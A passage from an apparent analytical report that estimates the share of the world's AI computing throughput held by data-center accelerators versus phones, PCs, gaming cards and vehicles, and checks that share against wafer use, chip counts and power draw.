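| Accelerators | 1,200 | 18,400 | 40,000 | 83,000 |
| Gaming cards and consoles | 13,600 | 28,000 | 36,400 | 44,000 |
| NPUs in phones, tablets and PCs | 13,000 | 34,000 | 52,000 | 67,000 |
| Vehicles | 1,200 | 3,300 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

The accelerator rows count chips sold, including some that buyers had not yet installed. The FP32 figures for accelerators are midpoints of ranges, because TPUs and several other chips have no comparable rating.

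### The share in each format

The data-center share is the accelerators' total divided by the sum for each format. The ranges in parentheses come from the low and high cases for consumer devices, scaled back proportionally for the earlier dates. The March 2023 ranges also allow for an accelerator total between 0.4 and 0.8 million H100e.

| Date | FP32 | Dense FP16 | Dense 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
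| March 2023 | 0.6% (0.3–1.4%) | 5% (2–9%) | 4% (2–8%) |
| March 2025 | 5% (4–8%) | 29% (23–39%) | 22% (17–31%) |
| December 2025 | 7% (5–11%) | 41% (33–52%) | 30% (23–40%) |
| September 2026 | 10% (7–15%) | 54% (46–65%) | 42% (34–53%) |

Consumer hardware still has about nine tenths of the FP32 throughput, a little under half of the FP16 and a little over half of the 8-bit.

The FP16 column is the hardest to interpret. Most of the 13,000 exaFLOP/s for phones, tablets and PCs comes from ordinary cores, while the accelerators' figure is for matrix units. Leaving out the row for phones, tablets and PCs raises the data-center share to 65%. Many NPUs can also run FP16, but their makers rarely publish a rate. If every NPU in a phone, tablet or PC ran FP16 at half its 8-bit speed, the data-center share would fall to 38%.

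Consumer hardware has its smallest share of computing power in the arithmetic used for training. Gaming cards' combined FP16 throughput falls to about 11,000 exaFLOP/s if they accumulate results in 32 bits, while an H100 keeps its full rate. Data centers would then have about 79% of the total if we count only matrix units. The newest iPhones, Macs and Intel laptops also have matrix units in their GPUs, but including them would probably raise the consumer share only from about a fifth to a quarter.

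The delay between sale and installation lowers every figure in the last row. If accelerators start running one quarter after they are sold, about 33 million H100e were in operation in September 2026. The data-center share would then be 36% in 8-bit and 48% in FP16. With a delay of two quarters, the shares would be 31% and 42%. So data centers have probably bought more FP16 throughput than exists in consumer GPUs, but they may not yet be running more.

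The accelerator total could be too low. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large AI data centers had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of 44 million, while extending Epoch AI's sales figures gives only about 36 million for the end of July. The 60 sites include capacity that is still under construction, and the 12 million may include it too, so the 44 million can't be treated as a count of working chips alone. If it is right, though, and sales continued at the estimated rate, the September total would be about 50 million, which would raise the 8-bit share from 42% to 46%.

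### The arithmetic of the shift

A change in share depends only on the starting split and on how fast the two stocks grow relative to each other. If accelerators start with a share $s$ and grow by a factor $g$ per year, while consumer hardware grows by a factor $h$, the data-center share after $t$ years is:

$$S(t) = \frac{s\,g^t}{s\,g^t + (1-s)\,h^t}$$

Suppose accelerators and consumer hardware each start with 50 units of computing power, and accelerators grow 3.3-fold per year while consumer hardware grows 1.2-fold. After one year, accelerators have 165 units and consumer hardware has 60, so the accelerators' share has risen from 50% to 73%.

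Some evidence supports both rates. Accelerator sales grew 3.3-fold per year from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the FP32 throughput of gaming cards has grown about 1.24-fold per year since March 2023. More recent growth rates for accelerators are lower. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives 2.5-fold per year for quarterly sales, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives 2.6-fold per year for 8-bit capacity.

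Sales and stocks can also grow at different rates. The stock of accelerators grew about fivefold in 2023, fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Each increase was larger than steady 2.5-fold annual growth in sales would suggest, because the stock from earlier years was small and added little to the total. As that older stock becomes larger, the two rates converge.

Epoch AI expected growth in 2026 to be similar to 2025's. The largest cloud companies had been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimated that 70% growth in AI spending would increase computing capacity two- to threefold. A growth factor of 2.0 is therefore a sensible low case.

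The next table shows the data-center share one year after an even split.

| Accelerator growth per year | Consumer hardware flat | Consumer hardware 1.2-fold | Consumer hardware 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | 67% | 63% | 57% |
| 2.6-fold | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| 3.3-fold | 77% | 73% | 69% |
| 4.1-fold | 80% | 77% | 73% |

The right-hand column fits recent 8-bit growth best. Between March 2025 and September 2026, the accelerators' 8-bit total grew 4.5-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, and the consumer total grew 1.8-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Consumer hardware grew faster than 1.2-fold a year because people were replacing 5- or 10-TOPS phones with 35-TOPS ones. If the consumer total had not grown after March 2025, the data-center share would have reached 56% by September 2026 instead of 42%.

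That source of growth is temporary. Once most phones in use have a fast NPU, total throughput can grow only as fast as new NPUs improve and the number of phones rises, and phone shipments are falling. Growth in consumer 8-bit throughput should therefore slow from 1.5-fold towards 1.2-fold, perhaps within a few years.

From a 42% share of 8-bit computing power in September 2026, data centers would reach half in about seven months, around May 2027, if accelerator capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and consumer capacity grew 1.5-fold. With growth of 3.3-fold and 1.2-fold, it would take four months. With the slowest accelerator growth and the fastest consumer growth in the table, data centers would reach half by the end of 2027.

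FP32 is different because accelerator makers have put little effort into improving it. From March 2025 to September 2026, the total FP32 throughput of accelerators grew about 1.95-fold per year, and that of consumer devices grew about 1.27-fold. At those rates, data centers would not reach half of all FP32 throughput until late 2031.

### Which assumption moves the result most

The test below starts from the 8-bit share of 42% in September 2026 and changes one assumption at a time.

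| Change | Data-center share |
|---|---|
| Graphics cards last 4 years, or 8 (central case: 6) | 44%, or 41% |
| GenAI phones average 25 TOPS, or 45 (central case: 35) | 44%, or 40% |
| Accelerators start running one quarter after sale, or two | 36%, or 31% |
| Leave out NPUs in phones, tablets and PCs | 62% |
| Use dense FP16, or FP32 | 54%, or 10% |

Number format affects the data-center share most. Switching between FP32 and dense FP16 changes the share by 44 percentage points, more than all the consumer ranges combined could change it within one format. Whether NPUs are counted has the next largest effect, at 20 points.

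The assumed card lifetime affects the data-center share by only two or three percentage points, because the oldest cards are slow and many have no matrix units. Old cards do count toward the FP32 total, but even there the share only falls from 11% to just under 10%.

The throughput assumed for the average phone has a modest effect on the data-center share as long as it is realistic. Wrongly assuming that all 4.7 billion phones have a flagship's 60 TOPS would cut the data-center share of the world's 8-bit throughput to 19%, a larger change than leaving out NPUs altogether.

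Part of the data centers' gain since 2022 came from chips that run low-precision arithmetic very fast, and this effect may also stop growing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that most of the easy gains from reducing precision were gone by 2025, because common AI formats had already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Future changes in the share should then depend more on how many chips are sold and less on new number formats.

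### A small share of the silicon

Chip production is a partly independent check. Chipmakers build processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon shipped in 2025 used about 12% of the world's supply of advanced logic wafers, those made with 3- to 5-nanometer technology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the rest.

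At first sight, 12% of the silicon looks too little to supply a large share of the throughput. The sum shows that it is enough:

1. The supply of advanced wafers for 2025 chips was about 3.2–3.5 million. Twelve percent of that is roughly 400,000 wafers.
2. The four companies sold about 12.8 million H100e in 2025, or 25,300 exa-operations per second in 8-bit. That is about 63,000 TOPS per wafer.
3. Gaming cards sold in 2025 added about 12,000 exa-operations per second, GenAI phones 16,000, and laptops and tablets about 5,000. That makes 33,000 in total.
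4. Dividing the 33,000 among the other 2.9 million wafers gives about 11,000 TOPS per wafer, less than a fifth of the accelerators' figure.

Accelerators therefore used 12% of the wafers and provided about 43% of the new 8-bit throughput in these groups. This is approximate because some of the other wafers went into server processors and network chips, which the comparison leaves out. Epoch AI's wafer figure also includes chips that NVIDIA and AMD had in inventory, so the true throughput per wafer for accelerators sold was probably higher.

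Data-center accelerators deliver more computing power per square millimeter than consumer chips because designers devote more of their area to AI calculations. The H100's main chip measures 814 square millimeters and delivers 1,979 TOPS, or 2.4 TOPS per square millimeter. A recent iPhone chip measures about 100 square millimeters and has a 35 TOPS NPU, or 0.35 TOPS per square millimeter, because most of its area goes to the CPU, GPU, camera circuits and memory caches. An RTX 5090 delivers about 1.1 TOPS per square millimeter because a gaming card also needs hardware for drawing images. Accelerators can also run at hundreds of watts, while a phone has to stay cool enough to hold.

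The wafer check supports the estimated size of the data-center share, but it is a poor guide to changes in it. Epoch AI finds that newly installed AI computing power grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, yet the wafer share stayed at about 11% because total wafer output rose and newer designs deliver more computing power from the same wafer area. The mix of products also affects computing power per wafer. NVIDIA's H20 uses the same die as the H100 but counts as only 0.15 H100e, because much of the die is switched off to comply with US export rules. In Epoch AI's data, H20 sales fell from about 960,000 in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025.

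High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have limited accelerator production more than logic has. The four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Other buyers had most of the advanced logic, so Epoch AI thinks AI companies could have obtained more of it by outbidding them. If AI companies do so now that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are moving to 3-nanometer technology, some of the extra accelerators would replace phone and PC chips. The data-center share would rise because there would be more accelerators and fewer consumer chips.

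### Counting chips

The data-center share is much smaller when measured by chip count than by wafers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips for AI work, which is close to this report's definition of an accelerator.

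Epoch AI's sales data agree with that baseline. They include about 870,000 accelerators for 2022, which would be 1% of high-end chips only if the world made 87 million such chips that year. Apple alone sold more than twice that many iPhones, so the true share was probably well under 1%.

The figures of under 1% for 2022 and 12% for 2025 measure different things, so they don't show twelvefold growth. Sastry and colleagues' figure is a share of chips, while Epoch AI's is a share of wafers. One H100 die takes as much silicon as about eight phone chips, so a 1% share by count could be 7 or 8% by area. Neither figure measures the data-center share of throughput, which was about 4% in 8-bit arithmetic in early 2023.

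The consulting firm Deloitte compares accelerators with chips of every kind. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* forecasts fewer than 20 million generative AI chips for 2026 and gives this as roughly 0.2% of all chips by volume. The total is 1.05 trillion, the estimate for chips sold in 2025, so the percentage should be:

$$\frac{20 \times 10^{6}}{1.05 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.002\%$$

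The published percentage is a hundred times too high. Correcting it doesn't weaken Deloitte's main point that a tiny number of AI chips brings in about half of the industry's revenue, and if anything makes the contrast stronger. The AI chips average $25,000 each ($500 billion in revenue divided by 20 million chips), compared with 74 cents for all chips sold in 2025.

Converting the 20 million chips directly into throughput would also be unreliable. Deloitte starts from 800,000 wafers that a leading maker had secured for its main chip and assumes 20 chips per wafer, which gives 16 million. It then divides by the maker's market share of about 80% to get 20 million. If the maker is NVIDIA and each of the 16 million chips is as fast as a GB200's GPU, they would total 40 million H100e in one year, while Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 22 million for NVIDIA in 2026. Deloitte may be counting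 the two dies in each package separately, or its forecast may be too high.

Most of the trillion chips are poor indicators of computing power. They include memory, sensors and power controllers, many of which do no general arithmetic.

### Thirty gigawatts of Fortnite players

Electricity is another possible measure, because companies now describe AI data centers in gigawatts. In early 2026, while discussing a deal between AMD and Meta for up to six gigawatts of computing hardware, Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney said that players of his company's game Fortnite had up to 30 gigawatts (Zuhair, *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*).

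Fortnite has 110 to 120 million monthly players. Dividing 30 gigawatts by 115 million gives about 260 watts per player, which is plausible for a mid-range gaming PC or a little high for a PlayStation 5. It looks too high as an average, though, because Fortnite also runs on phones and the Nintendo Switch, which use far less power. If a third of players were on such devices, the others would have to average nearly 400 watts. Zuhair also notes that the 30 gigawatts covers the whole player base, and only a fraction of players are online at once.

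Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100e sold by late 2025 draw more than 10 gigawatts, counting only the chips. By its calculation, other server parts raise the power 1.53-fold, networking and management equipment 1.14-fold, and cooling and electrical losses 1.4-fold. Together they multiply the chips' power by 2.44, for a total of about 24 gigawatts. This total is fairer to compare with the 260 watts for a complete PC.

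Fortnite players' devices would therefore draw somewhat more power than all the AI data centers could have drawn with those 15 million H100e, but they would perform fewer operations per second. If every player had a PC with an RTX 3060 drawing 170 watts and other parts drawing 90, the 115 million PCs would perform 11,700 exa-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, equal to 5.9 million H100s. The data centers would have two and a half times that throughput while using about 20% less power.

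In FP32, the players' cards would again be ahead, with about 1,460 exaFLOP/s against roughly 600 to 800 for the accelerators. If the players all had PlayStation 5s instead, their total would still be nearly 1,200 exaFLOP/s in FP32, but zero when counting only matrix units. The same power can therefore provide very different amounts of AI throughput, even among gaming machines.

Peak throughput per watt varies widely, as the next table shows. The power ratings cover the whole card for graphics cards, the chip for data-center accelerators, and only the NPU for the phone.

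| Hardware | Power, watts | Dense 8-bit TOPS | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 170 | 102 | 0.6 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 400 | 297 | 0.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 838 | 1.5 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 400 | 624 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 1,979 | 2.8 |
| GPU in a GB200 system | 1,200 | 5,000 | 4.2 |
| Phone NPU | 1–2 | 35 | 18–35 |

Some of the spread in performance per watt comes from the chips' age. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so gaming cards that are several years old do less per watt than a stock of mostly new accelerators. The rest comes from design. For example, the H20 is newer than the A100 but has less than half its throughput per watt because NVIDIA had to limit its speed.

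Using watts creates the opposite problem for GenAI phones. It would make them look almost negligible, although they have nearly a third of consumer hardware's 8-bit throughput. At two watts each, the NPUs in the 1.06 billion phones would draw about 2 gigawatts, a fifteenth of Sweeney's figure for Fortnite. The NPUs probably draw more in short bursts at full speed, but even at five watts each they would need only 5 gigawatts. Their combined peak is 37,000 exa-operations per second, equal to 19 million H100s and about three times the peak of the hypothetical Fortnite PCs.
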